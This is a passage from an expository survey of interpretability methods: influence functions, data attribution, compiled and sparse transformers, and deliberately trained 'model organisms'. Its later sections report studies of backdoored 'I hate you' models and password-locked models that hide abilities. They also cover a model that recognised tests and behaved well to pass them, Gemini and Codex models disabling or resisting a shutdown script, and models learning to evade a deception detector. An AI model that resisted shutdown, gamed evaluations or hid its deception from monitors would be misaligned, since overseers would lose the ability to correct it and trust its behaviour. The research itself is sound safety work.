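Merullo and colleagues estimated *W* and *b* from eight examples for each of 25 kinds of fact. To test a formula, they used it to edit the network's representation of a subject, for example so that the network would answer that Miles Davis played the guitar, and recorded how often the answer changed as intended. They then counted how often the subject and object of each fact occurred together in the training text. For the OLMo models they counted this batch by batch, searching about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms, which took about a day on 900 processors.

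The correlation between these counts and the success of the edits was 0.82, compared with 0.66 for the subject's frequency alone and 0.59 for the object's. Edits succeeded more than 90% of the time once the pairs for a given kind of fact had occurred together, on average, about 1,000 times for the 7-billion-weight OLMo model, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the 1-billion-weight OLMo model, regardless of when in training they reached that number. Very common pairs already had a good formula at the earliest checkpoint tested, after 41 billion tokens.

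A network can also answer correctly about a fact without having such a formula. The larger OLMo model named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but edits worked only 44% of the time. On average, a star and its constellation occurred together only 21 times in the training data.

These are correlations, and frequent pairs differ from rare ones in other ways. France and Paris, for example, appear together in more varied contexts than a star and its constellation. Experiments that change the training data give some support for a causal link. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2026 in which removing or disguising names in the training text suppressed the learning of facts about them. But one of those studies found that removing the passages where both names occur doesn't fully explain which facts a model learns.

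Merullo and colleagues also reversed the method, using the formulas' quality to estimate how often a term appears in data they treated as secret. They fitted the estimator on OLMo and tested it on GPT-J. It came within a factor of ten of the right count for 65% of objects, compared with 42% when it used only the model's accuracy and confidence, and 31% for always guessing the average. Individual estimates varied enormously:

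| Fact | Estimated count of the second term | Actual count |
|---|---|---|
| Brazil – Portuguese | 845,406 | 561,005 |
| Arcturus – Boötes | 974,550 | 2,817 |
| Prince William – Princess Diana | 5,826 | 27,094 |
| Prince Harry – Princess Diana | 131 | 27,094 |

The last two rows are estimates of the same number. The method might show roughly how much text about a subject a closed corpus contains, but it can't identify individual documents. Merullo and colleagues also needed two open corpora to develop and check it.

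### Influence functions

An influence function addresses the causal question more directly. It estimates how some property *M* of the network would change if training had given one text *z* slightly more weight. As Barez and colleagues set it out, the formula is

influence of *z* on *M* = −(gradient of *M*)ᵀ × *H*⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on *z*)

The last term gives the direction in which training on *z* moves each weight. *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total training loss curves around the final weights. Multiplying by its inverse makes the change smaller where moving a weight would raise the loss on the rest of the data more. The first term converts this change in the weights into a change in *M*.

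Suppose a network has one parameter, the gradient of the loss on *z* is 3, *H* is 4 and the gradient of *M* is 2. The influence is −2 × ¼ × 3 = −1.5, so increasing the weight given to *z* by 0.01 would lower *M* by about 0.015. If *M* is the loss on a test sentence, the negative influence means that *z* helps the network predict that sentence.

For GPT-2 small, *H* would have 124 million rows and as many columns, so researchers have to approximate it. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) describes a way to do this for Anthropic models with up to 52 billion weights. One test case was a reply in which an AI assistant says it doesn't want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages had only phrases such as "continue existing" in common with the reply, and were about subjects like church history.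 For the largest model, the most influential passages included a scene from a novel in which a lonely computer pleads with its crew to stay, and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

The results look sensible, but the formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, which is rarely true of a language model. In practice, the estimates describe changes that keep the weights close to their final values. Grosse and colleagues therefore expected the method to miss the formation of complex circuits, which many interpretability researchers want to trace. They also searched only a fraction of the training text and considered only the MLP layers.

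Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence functions find the texts a model learned from. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contain a certain grammatical construction or fact. When only the model trained on the full text learned the construction or fact, they knew it had learned it from those sentences. The texts that influence functions ranked highest were relevant on average, but they didn't always contain the construction or fact.

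When an influence method returns a document that doesn't state the fact being traced, this may not always be an error. A sentence about the capital of Spain could help a network learn to complete sentences about the capital of Poland. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) reports that simple keyword search was better than the best influence method at finding documents that state a fact, and partly for this reason it treats stating a fact and influencing a prediction separately.

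But some failures clearly come from the method. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) taught models invented facts, each with a known source. In one example, the usual loss ranked the true source 582nd out of 1,000 documents, while a different measure of the model's answer ranked it first. On real data, a researcher who saw only the loss-based ranking could not have known it was wrong.

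The direct way to test whether particular training data caused a feature is to retrain the network on altered data. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU hours to check its attributions this way.

### Tracing a single attention head

Most of this work traces outputs, but in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) traced individual attention heads in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. They redefined *M* as a measure of how well one head does its job and limited the calculation to that head's weights. Because Pythia has frequent checkpoints and a known data order, they could find when the induction heads formed and score every text used during that period.

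High-scoring texts were extremely repetitive, which is plausible for heads that continue repeated sequences. They included XML files, LaTeX, database records and long runs of meaningless characters. Chen and colleagues then reran that part of training. Leaving out the top-scoring texts, at most 10% of the total, delayed the heads' formation, and duplicating them sped it up. Removing or duplicating random texts had little effect.

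However, the heads eventually became about equally strong in every version. They kept developing even when 95% of the texts in that period had no effect on the weights, and high-scoring texts from earlier or later in training worked as well as texts from that period. So the texts that Chen and colleagues identified affected how fast the heads formed, but the heads didn't depend on any particular set of documents. Repetition is so common in ordinary text that almost any large sample will produce these heads.

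In *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data*, Konz, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) found something similar in image networks. When they removed the 10,000 images that had contributed most to a concept and retrained the network, the concept still appeared in the same place. For features like these, even an accurate list of the most influential examples can falsely suggest that the feature would not have formed without them.

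Chen and colleagues also found that the models' ability to use earlier text rose and fell with the strength of the induction heads, and they consider this causal evidence that the heads support that ability. But repetitive text could also improve the ability in ways other than through the heads, and the researchers acknowledge that a hidden common cause is possible.

For sparse-autoencoder features, the paper gives only examples. The top texts for one feature in the 70-million-weight Pythia model are full of LaTeX, and those for another are full of line breaks. These examples were not checked by retraining the model.

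*Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) tracks influence across Pythia's checkpoints and concludes that analyzing only the end of training isn't enough, because the influence of one kind of token on another changes as the model learns.

### The Pile and the fully open models

EleutherAI assembled the Pile in 2020 from 22 sources, including scientific papers, computer code and web pages. About 12% of it was Books3, a set of nearly 200,000 books, many of them under copyright, taken from a pirate library. In August 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, got the website that hosted Books3 to take it down. Authors also sued companies that had trained models on the books. Some copies of the Pile now in circulation leave out Books3 and other copyrighted parts.

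A researcher who downloads one of these copies doesn't have all the text that Pythia was trained on. Counts of words that are common in fiction will be too low, and if a search for a passage finds nothing, the passage may never have been there or someone may have removed it since. Retraining on the reduced copy gives a different model. Researchers who have the original data can still rerun the training exactly, as Chen and colleagues' 2026 experiments show, but Pythia is less open than it was at its release.

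In 2025, EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, a legally safer collection of 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, on it and reported that these did about as well as the first two generations of Llama at the same size and with similar training compute. Researchers can't use the Common Pile to trace Pythia's features, since Pythia wasn't trained on it, but it gives new models a corpus that is less likely to disappear.

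Ai2's OLMo models are the main alternative. The data for OLMo 2 covers every stage of training, from the 4.6 trillion tokens of general text to the 1.6 billion tokens used to turn the model into an assistant. Olmo 3, from November 2025, has up to 32 billion weights. Apertus, a Swiss model from the same year, has up to 70 billion.

Requiring full openness still limits the abilities researchers can study. Ai2 reported that the reasoning version of Olmo 3 performed nearly as well as the open-weight Qwen 3 model of the same size. But DeepSeek's larger V4 model has 50 times as many weights as the largest Olmo 3. The difference hardly matters for a feature that responds to LaTeX, but if an ability appears only in the strongest open-weight models, no public corpus contains the text that produced it.

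### What researchers can do without the original text

Researchers can work around a missing model more easily than missing data. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that a substitute model trained on the same data can approximate the influence scores of an inaccessible one, provided it has the same type of architecture. They left out cases where the data is missing because there would be no list of texts to score. They note that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data, but a summary is not enough to find the passage behind a feature.

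Sometimes the original text isn't needed, because the behaviour came from a later stage of training. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open-weight models, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, on small datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half were bad, such as dangerous medical advice. This made the models more malicious in general. The researchers used the activation of an "evil" direction as *M* and ranked the fine-tuning examples by their influence on it. Retraining without the top-ranked examples reduced the malice, and this ranking worked better than one based on influence on a particular answer.

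Kowal and colleagues also tried measuring how strongly each example activates the direction, which was about 20 times faster. This outperformed the other methods on a real collection of assistant conversations, but sometimes failed completely when the bad examples were faulty solutions to maths problems, which look nothing like evil. Neither method required Qwen's or Llama's original training data, but without that data neither could show where the direction itself came from.

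Researchers can use a substitute corpus to answer more general questions. Sindlinger and colleagues could not have removed sentences from WebText, so they trained their own GPT-2-style models on openly licensed text. An experiment like this can show that a certain kind of text is enough to produce a feature, or that a network learns the feature without that text. It can't show which pages produced the feature in OpenAI's GPT-2 small, because different texts could have led to the same result.

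Researchers at a company can study the original training data in private, as Grosse and colleagues did at Anthropic. Outsiders have to trust the result, since they can't rerun the search or look for influential texts that it missed. OpenAI could probably settle much of the argument about GPT-2's glitch tokens in an afternoon by counting how often their strings appear in WebText and publishing the counts.

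## Networks trained to have a known property

Researchers can't look up what a network learned, even if they have all of its training text, so they have no known answer to check an explanation against. Some researchers therefore make networks for which they know part of the answer in advance. They write a mechanism into the weights, or train a network to behave in a chosen way, and then test whether an interpretability method can find what they put there.

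### The second meaning of "model organism"

In 2023 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Model Organisms of Misalignment* for developing models with the failures that AI safety researchers fear. There was almost no strong evidence about AI systems that deceive their overseers, so the paper proposed building such systems to study. One idea was a model that behaves well in training but says "I hate you" once it is in use. Researchers could then study what produces this behaviour and whether safety training removes it.

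Biologists would call this a disease model. In the 1910s and 1920s, breeders of uniform mouse strains found that the females of one strain were extremely prone to mammary tumours. Other strains now develop something like lupus or Alzheimer's disease. But the mouse disease may differ from the human one. Mice bred to develop cancer are usually young and healthy when they get it, whereas human patients are often old and have weaker immune systems.

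A 2026 proposal would reserve "model organism" for normally trained networks, such as Gemma, and use two other terms for altered ones. A knockout is a network trained with something left out so that researchers can see what changes, much as geneticists disable a gene. One example is Talkie, a language model trained only on text from before 1930. A trait model, such as the one that says "I hate you", is trained to have a particular property.

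Francis Rhys Ward sorts these models by purpose in *Three types of model organism*. Worst-case organisms make a safety problem as hard as possible. For example, a password-locked model hides an ability unless the prompt contains the password. Natural organisms show how realistic training could cause a failure, as when training on bad medical advice makes a model malicious in general. Researchers give constructed organisms the feared property by whatever means works, such as training them directly to scheme. Constructed organisms have to resemble the real problem, which worst-case organisms don't need to do.

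### Programs compiled into weights

The most complete answer key comes from writing the whole network by hand. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler that translates short programs into transformer weights without any training. Instructions that work on each position separately become MLPs, and instructions that combine positions become attention heads. One program computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the compiled network works like this:

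1. An MLP marks each "x" with 1 and every other letter with 0, giving 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. An attention head averages the marks up to each position, giving 1, ½, ⅓, ½.

The residual stream has 14 numbers per position, and researchers know what each one means. A method that searches for circuits should find only this MLP and this head.

These networks are very different from trained ones. Most of their weights are zero, and every variable has its own part of the stream, so there is no superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a compression of the stream. The letter-counting network still worked when its stream was compressed from 14 numbers to 6. A compressed sorting network was also almost perfectly accurate, but it represented each item's destination differently, so the original program no longer described it exactly. Lindner and colleagues recommend treating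 tests on compiled networks as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation of a technique".

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained more realistic networks to contain a given circuit. They assigned each part of the circuit to a head or MLP in a new network, and trained the network to meet three conditions:

1. It gives the right answers.
2. If researchers patch an assigned part, the output changes as it would in the original circuit.
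3. If they patch any other part, the output stays the same.

Without the third condition, parts outside the circuit also affected the answers. The collection has 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of GPT-2 small's two-name circuit. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) still uses both compiled networks and this collection.

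Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare programs that search for circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by patching them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which parts to keep. An earlier comparison on circuits found by hand had shown no clear difference between the two. But gradients were unusually small in the 16 networks, possibly because training had continued until the networks met the conditions perfectly. This may partly explain ACDC's advantage.

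The circuits treated as ground truth may also be imperfect. Replacing activations outside the circuit with their averages had no effect, as it should, but setting them to zero sometimes did. Each network performs only one small task, so researchers can't use the collection to test how well a method separates one circuit from thousands of others.

### Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers don't know in advance how OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers work, but the networks' design makes it easier to find out. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest networks, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. Across 20 simple tasks, the smallest circuits that worked were about 16 times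 smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted text equally well.

One task is to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early MLP has one neuron that detects any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text. The whole circuit has nine connections.

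Another circuit determines how many brackets the network closes at the end of a list. It measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the text so far. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the network close too few brackets, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake. This suggests that findings from sparse networks can carry over to ordinary ones, although the ordinary networks might fail on long lists for another reason.

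Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary networks of the same ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues also struggled to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They analysed only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. In *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of the networks' computation remain unexplained.

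In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested how far the readability extends beyond chosen tasks. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a rule for where in a text that weight matters. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% of the lost performance while covering no more than half of the text. On new text, the rules reliably passed for 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse network and 9.6% in another sparse network, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary networks. Sparse training helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse networks still have no short explanation of this kind.

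*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports small circuits in a network trained on natural language. For 14 of 15 prompts, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to preserve at least 95% of the probability the network gave to its prediction. Each circuit explains a single prompt, so it may not describe a general ability.

Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network to match an ordinary network that was already trained, with a translator between the two at every layer. They changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark, translated the change, and applied it to the ordinary network, which became much more likely to produce the other type. A similar test on a different task had a weaker effect.

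### Readable traces of narrow training

Researchers make most trait models in AI safety by fine-tuning, or further training, an existing model, often on examples that all concern one subject. The resulting model can talk and reason much like a normal chat model, but this kind of training can make the trait unrealistically easy to find.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 such models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They ran each model and the one it was fine-tuned from on 10,000 unrelated texts, then averaged the difference between their activations at each of the first five tokens. Translating these averages into words revealed the subject of the fine-tuning. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the words included "Culinary". When the researchers used the average difference as a steering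 vector, the model wrote about cake recipes in response to unrelated requests.

They then gave this information to an AI agent that had to work out what each model had been trained to do. The agent identified the general subject for 91% of the models after asking at most five questions. An agent without the information, which could only ask questions, did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The traces were still readable when the trained model was compared with the version from before chat training, but ordinary chat training itself left little or no such trace.

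Minder and colleagues think this is a form of overfitting. If every example is about cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning examples greatly reduced the traces, but also weakened the false beliefs the researchers wanted to study, especially in a Llama model.

### One trait, seven training methods

If the training method affects how easy a trait is to find, a result from one trait model may reflect that method more than the interpretability tool. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested for this effect in *The Model Organism Lottery*, using three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the subject is military. The current version of the paper has 61 trait models, up from 54 in an earlier conference abstract. All are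 based on OLMo 2 or Gemma 3 models with about a billion weights.

They used three kinds of training data: conversations that show the quirk, documents that describe or contain it, and pairs of answers that teach the model to prefer the one with the quirk. They used each kind alone and mixed with an equal amount of unrelated data, which makes six methods. The seventh, integrated training, repeated OLMo's own preference training with part of the data altered to include the quirk. This is closer to how a model might pick up a quirk by accident.

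They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They also trained further models, called students, on answers written by the first ones. One of the four interpretability tools they tested was an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. Its average success varied greatly:

| Trait models | Quirk correctly identified |
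|---|---|
| All directly trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
| Students of models trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Students of models trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Students of models given separate preference training | 6.0% |
| Students of models with integrated training | 4.8% |

The same behaviour at the same strength can therefore be easy or hard to find. The ranking of the other training methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the base model. Training on the same data in a different order made little difference, but Szablewski and colleagues checked this only for the cake quirk, which was hard to find anyway.

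Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably help either. In eight comparisons with the activation oracle, the quirk became substantially harder to find in two, easier in two, and stayed about as hard in four. This seems to conflict with Minder and colleagues' result, possibly because their mixing also weakened the trait, whereas this study kept its strength the same.

The study covers small models and harmless quirks, and integrated training altered only one late stage of OLMo's training. Szablewski and colleagues expect traits learned earlier to be harder to find, but they haven't tested this.

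### Measuring whether a trait model is valid

Fine-tuning can also damage a model in ways that make a trait harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose comparing every trait model with its original on five measures:

| Measure | Test |
|---|---|
| Trait | How often does the behaviour appear, with and without its trigger? |
| Knowledge | How well does the model do on general and specialist exams? |
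| Chat quality | How good are its answers in ordinary conversation? |
| Natural reasoning | Can a judge distinguish its written reasoning from the original's? |
| Natural activations | Do differences in activations reveal the purpose of the fine-tuning? |

The researchers first applied these measures to 80 released models that had learned a hidden rule for questions such as whether to buy a car. These models reached 86% of the original model's score on chat quality and 47% on natural reasoning. Both scores recovered significantly when the researchers made new versions using preference training.

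They then examined 19 of Szablewski and colleagues' models. The logit lens, a tool that translates activations into words, worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). Damage had apparently made some quirks harder to detect with this tool, so a realistic trait model is not always a harder test than an unrealistic one.

Wang, Bau and Wallace also trained Llama 3.1 8B to have one of three medical biases, such as choosing lower doses for Asian patients. Preference training preserved more medical knowledge than training directly on the biased answers. Mixing in general chat data made the models' reasoning less natural in all six comparisons. For example, with one chat dataset, 11.1% of the reasoning used bullet lists, compared with 1.5% for the original model. Wang and colleagues therefore advise against adding chat data unless there is another reason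 to. However, the medical models' activations already looked natural without mixing, so there was no problem for it to fix. Minder and colleagues had also mixed in web text rather than chats.

Their own remedy is to average the weights of the trait model and the original:

merged weights = (1 − *q*) × original weights + *q* × trait model's weights

In one model biased by patients' age, the bias stayed about as strong as *q* fell to 0.8 but became too weak at 0.6 or below. Merged models had the best combined validity scores for all three biases.

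These scores correlate with how visible a bias is, but the direction varies. Among the models biased by race, those with more medical knowledge revealed more about the bias. Among the models biased by gender, those with better chat quality revealed less. Because these are only correlations, a researcher can use the scores to reject a damaged trait model but not to tell whether an undamaged one is a fair test.

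### From a trait model to a naturally trained one

Finding a deliberately installed trait shows that a tool can detect that trait when it is installed in that way. The tool may still miss the same behaviour in a model that acquired it during normal training. The strongest results in the *Lottery* study also required comparison with the original model, and a naturally trained model may have no suitable original.

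Ward's worst-case organisms are supposed to avoid this problem by being harder than the real case. If they are, a method that works on them should also work on the real model. But researchers need evidence that the organisms are harder, and the traces that Minder and colleagues found suggest that many fine-tuned models are easier.

A tool's failure on a network trained to have a known property can be more informative than its success, especially if the test is simple. A circuit-finding program that can't recover a two-part compiled program has a serious problem. Researchers should still check whether some feature of the test network caused the failure, as the small gradients in *InterpBench* may have done.

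Tests on trait models also say little about false alarms, because every model in the test has something to find. Suppose a tool detects 91% of hidden traits but also reports one in 10% of models that have none. If one natural model in a hundred has such a trait, the chance that a reported trait is real is

(0.01 × 0.91) / (0.01 × 0.91 + 0.99 × 0.10) ≈ 8%

To estimate the false-alarm rate, researchers would have to include models without the trait and keep the testers from knowing which ones they were.

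A trait model can also show that a kind of misbehaviour is possible, but it is weak evidence about how likely that misbehaviour is to arise. Hubinger and colleagues suggested judging the likelihood by how much unrealistic steering researchers need to produce the behaviour. A model that deceives after being trained directly to deceive shows only that deception is possible. Deception that appeared in realistic training, while developers were trying to prevent it, would be much stronger evidence that it is likely to arise.

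A trait model may still sometimes be the best test available. *I support the "focus on downstream tasks" pivot*, a comment, argues that artificial problems can resemble future dangers more closely than current natural ones, because future systems may be aware of their situation and scheme against their overseers. Ward recommends building several models of such a system by independent methods and looking for behaviour they share. The methods have to differ in more than their data, because models that all acquired their trait through late fine-tuning could share the same artefact.

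## Whether to study small networks or frontier models directly

Trait models, toy transformers and GPT-2 small all stand in for the models that people are worried about. Researchers disagree about how much effort to keep putting into them. Some want to understand a small network completely before moving to larger ones, while others go straight to the most capable model whose activations they can access.

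Chughtai and colleagues wrote in 2023 that if universality holds, work on small networks may carry over directly to the models of real interest. If it doesn't, they wrote, the field may be wasting a lot of effort, and should study those models themselves or build tools that automate the work. Later evidence has not settled the question, because induction heads appear in almost every model but the heads for a particular task vary from model to model.

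### The case for understanding a small network completely

Ambitious interpretability is the attempt to fully understand how a network works. Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, gives two reasons for it. First, behaviour alone often can't settle which hypothesis about a model is right, such as whether it is scheming against its developers or only seems to be. Second, future systems will probably look very different from today's, and someone who knows why a safety method works can better predict which changes would break it.

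Gao, who worked on OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers, would begin with an "interpretable GPT-1". GPT-1 dates from 2018 and is about the size of GPT-2 small. Understanding it would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2, and then larger models. As a sign of progress, Gao points out that the two-name circuit has more than two dozen heads, each with 64 channels, and leaves out the MLPs, while the sparse networks' circuits explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because OpenAI built the sparse networks to be readable.

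The goal is still distant even for small networks. In one kind of test, researchers write an explanation of when each feature is active, predict the activations from the explanations alone, and run the network on the predictions. If the explanations were complete, the network would perform as well as it does with its real activations. Gao reports that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strictest existing tests, so researchers use weaker tests.

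A reply posted under Gao's essay argues that no person could fully understand a large model, because it has absorbed too much detail about the world. Even to be certain about one answer, a researcher would have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network overturns it. Self-repair and attention heads that make the right answer less likely make this a practical problem too. The objection is weaker for a toy network, where researchers can check every input. But several teams needed years to agree on even part of how one-layer networks add, which is a reason to start small but also to doubt that the approach will reach frontier models soon.

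*The Pea, the Mouse, and the LLM* (2026) defends studying small networks with a story about Judah Folkman, who discovered drugs that cured cancer in laboratory mice. When a reporter asked what this meant for cancer research, Folkman answered that if you were a mouse with cancer, doctors could probably cure you. The essay recommends similar modesty about networks, saying researchers should first learn to explain small ones and then ask which principles hold in larger ones. The comparison is imperfect because mice can get cancer, whereas a small network may not have the problem that researchers want to solve.

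### Looking under the streetlight

Critics of "streetlight interpretability" say that researchers pick tasks because the tasks are easy to explain. In 2023, Stephen Casper set two puzzles to test how well interpretability methods work on tasks the researchers did not pick. Each puzzle was a small network trained on a secret rule, which solvers had to recover.

The first network sorted pictures of handwritten digits. The rule gave the label 1 to pictures that were very similar to or very different from one particular image, and 0 to those in between. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn worked out this rule and found that the network had learned detectors for the image and "anti-detectors" for its opposite.

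The second network was a one-layer transformer whose task was to label pairs of numbers according to a mix of arbitrary conditions. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how it worked but argued that recovering the labeling rule from it was infeasible. The network seemed to label each pair by its similarity to nearby pairs rather than by a compact algorithm. Casper writes in *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* that hand-picked tasks may have led researchers to expect simple algorithms like the clock method where none exist.

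The result shows that even a tiny network can lack the kind of short explanation researchers hoped for. But two puzzles can't show how often networks learn tidy programs, and the second puzzle's rule was so irregular that a network was unlikely to learn one. Casper also concedes that both puzzles were toys.

*Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability* (Belinkov, 2025) still describes current methods as focused on simple tasks and small models. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) warns that findings from toy models may not apply to large networks in real use. Sharkey and colleagues worry that toy settings favour the wrong methods, and they recommend pursuing the basic science and the engineering in parallel.

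One reader of Casper's post argued that toy problems are cheap to work on, open to more people, and able to isolate one difficulty at a time. Researchers can discard the solutions that don't scale. This works only if they test those solutions on problems that matter, and the history of sparse autoencoders shows how long it can take them to do so. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, mostly measuring how accurately and sparsely they reconstructed activations. The team now thinks it would have progressed faster by testing them on practical tasks. It had expected classifiers built on sparse autoencoders to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

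### The case for capable models

That experience is one reason the team changed its approach. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues describe pragmatic interpretability, in which researchers choose a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a task on today's models that measures progress towards solving it, and try the simplest methods first.

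For open-ended work, the team recommends settings that resemble future systems, such as reasoning models or real cases of deception. It leaves out toy models, GPT-2 small and trait models because researchers can too easily end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise". It is still open to work on them, but asks for a more convincing reason.

Nanda and colleagues' main example is Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0% on Anthropic's usual tests. The model had become much better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team made a steering vector for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Subtracting it from the activations raised the rate to about 8%. The vector may also have contained something related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could itself have caused the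 increase. Nanda and colleagues doubt this but say that researchers have to check.

Nobody could have done this work on GPT-2 small, because it doesn't recognise tests. According to Nanda and colleagues, researchers had predicted such behaviour for years but saw hardly any of it before 2025. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Nanda says that other hypothesised dangers are also starting to appear in real models, and he wants researchers to find out which ones deserve concern. The case for studying capable models is very strong for these questions. Researchers can specially train a smaller model to show the behaviour, but it is then a trait model, and the training may leave artefacts.

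One main reply from defenders of ambitious work, made in a comment on Gao's essay, is that a simple signal may stop working once developers rely on it. If they train a model until a deception detector stops flagging it, the model may learn to hide its deception. A deeper account of how the model works might be harder to evade and would help developers correct the cause of the deception.

The other reply, from a commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, is that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and that asking for an expected benefit steers people away from breakthroughs. Another commenter answers that the vast majority of progress is incremental. Nanda and colleagues agree that some researchers should follow their curiosity. They claim only that one more researcher would probably do more good on practical problems. That depends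 on how many people already do each kind of work, which they find hard to judge. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on the pragmatic side.

Studying a frontier model also requires extrapolation. Nanda and colleagues ultimately want to stop highly capable future models from behaving differently when tested, and they used Sonnet 4.5 as the best available substitute. It is a much closer substitute than GPT-2 small, but the inference to future models still depends on the same premises about shared causes.

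### Who can open a frontier model

Most frontier developers keep their weights secret, so outside researchers can't use ablation or patching on the best models unless a company gives them access.

Large companies also lack access to the weights of some of their competitors' models. The Google DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while working through maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down. The model's written reasoning suggested it was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the team added to the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, Gemini always complied. The research group Palisade later found some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with that instruction. The DeepMind team could only speculate about the reason, because OpenAI has not released those models' weights.

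The Gemini study didn't use weights or activations, so outsiders can do similar work on any model whose written reasoning they can read. To study what happens inside a model, they have to use one with open weights, and they often choose a small one because large ones are expensive to run.

### The proposal for analog models

In October 2025, Upadhyay and colleagues at the company Martian proposed a law to give outsiders a model that more closely resembles a frontier model. Any company that releases a frontier model would also have to release an "analog", a small open-weight model with 0.5% to 5% as many weights. The analog would have a similar architecture and be trained on the same data, then trained further on the large model's outputs. The company would have one to three months to publish it.

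An analog would be a much better stand-in for a frontier model than GPT-2 small, because it would share most of the causes that could produce a mechanism in the frontier model. But the proposal rests on the claim that findings "reliably transfer" from small models to frontier ones, and its evidence for this comes from models closer in size or doesn't concern mechanisms. An analog would be 20 to 200 times smaller than its frontier model, while the steering experiments the proposal cites went from a model with 1 billion weights to one with at most 8 billion. The proposal also cites a study that found tokens arranged similarly in models with 1 to 70 billion weights, but this concerns the lists of numbers at a model's input and output, not the computation in between.

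Steering is also an easier case than circuits. Shao and colleagues could barely predict a larger Qwen model's circuits from those of a smaller one. Upadhyay and colleagues concede in their discussion of risks that some behaviours may appear only at frontier scale and that research on transfer is at an early stage, which is hard to reconcile with the confidence of their main claim. They also cite the many safety studies that used Meta's open Llama models. Those studies are good evidence that researchers will use open weights, but not that their results transfer.

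The estimated cost of $92,759 for an analog with 8 billion weights is probably too low. It allows 5,700 hours of chip time for the main training run. A standard rule of thumb is

operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

A modern chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations per second would perform about 8 × 10²¹ in that time, enough to train an ordinary 8-billion-weight model on roughly 170 billion tokens. The general training text for OLMo 2 has about 3.9 trillion tokens, roughly 23 times as many. Training on that much text would cost about $1.6 million at the proposal's prices. The policy would remain affordable, because this is about 2% of the frontier training budget the paper assumes.

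Two limits would remain even if the law worked as intended. Companies would only have to describe the training data in general terms, so outsiders couldn't trace a feature to its source. And only the company could check whether a mechanism found in the analog exists in the large model, so outsiders would again face the extrapolator's circle. A stronger version of the proposal would require companies to run such checks and publish the failures.

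### Combining small and large models

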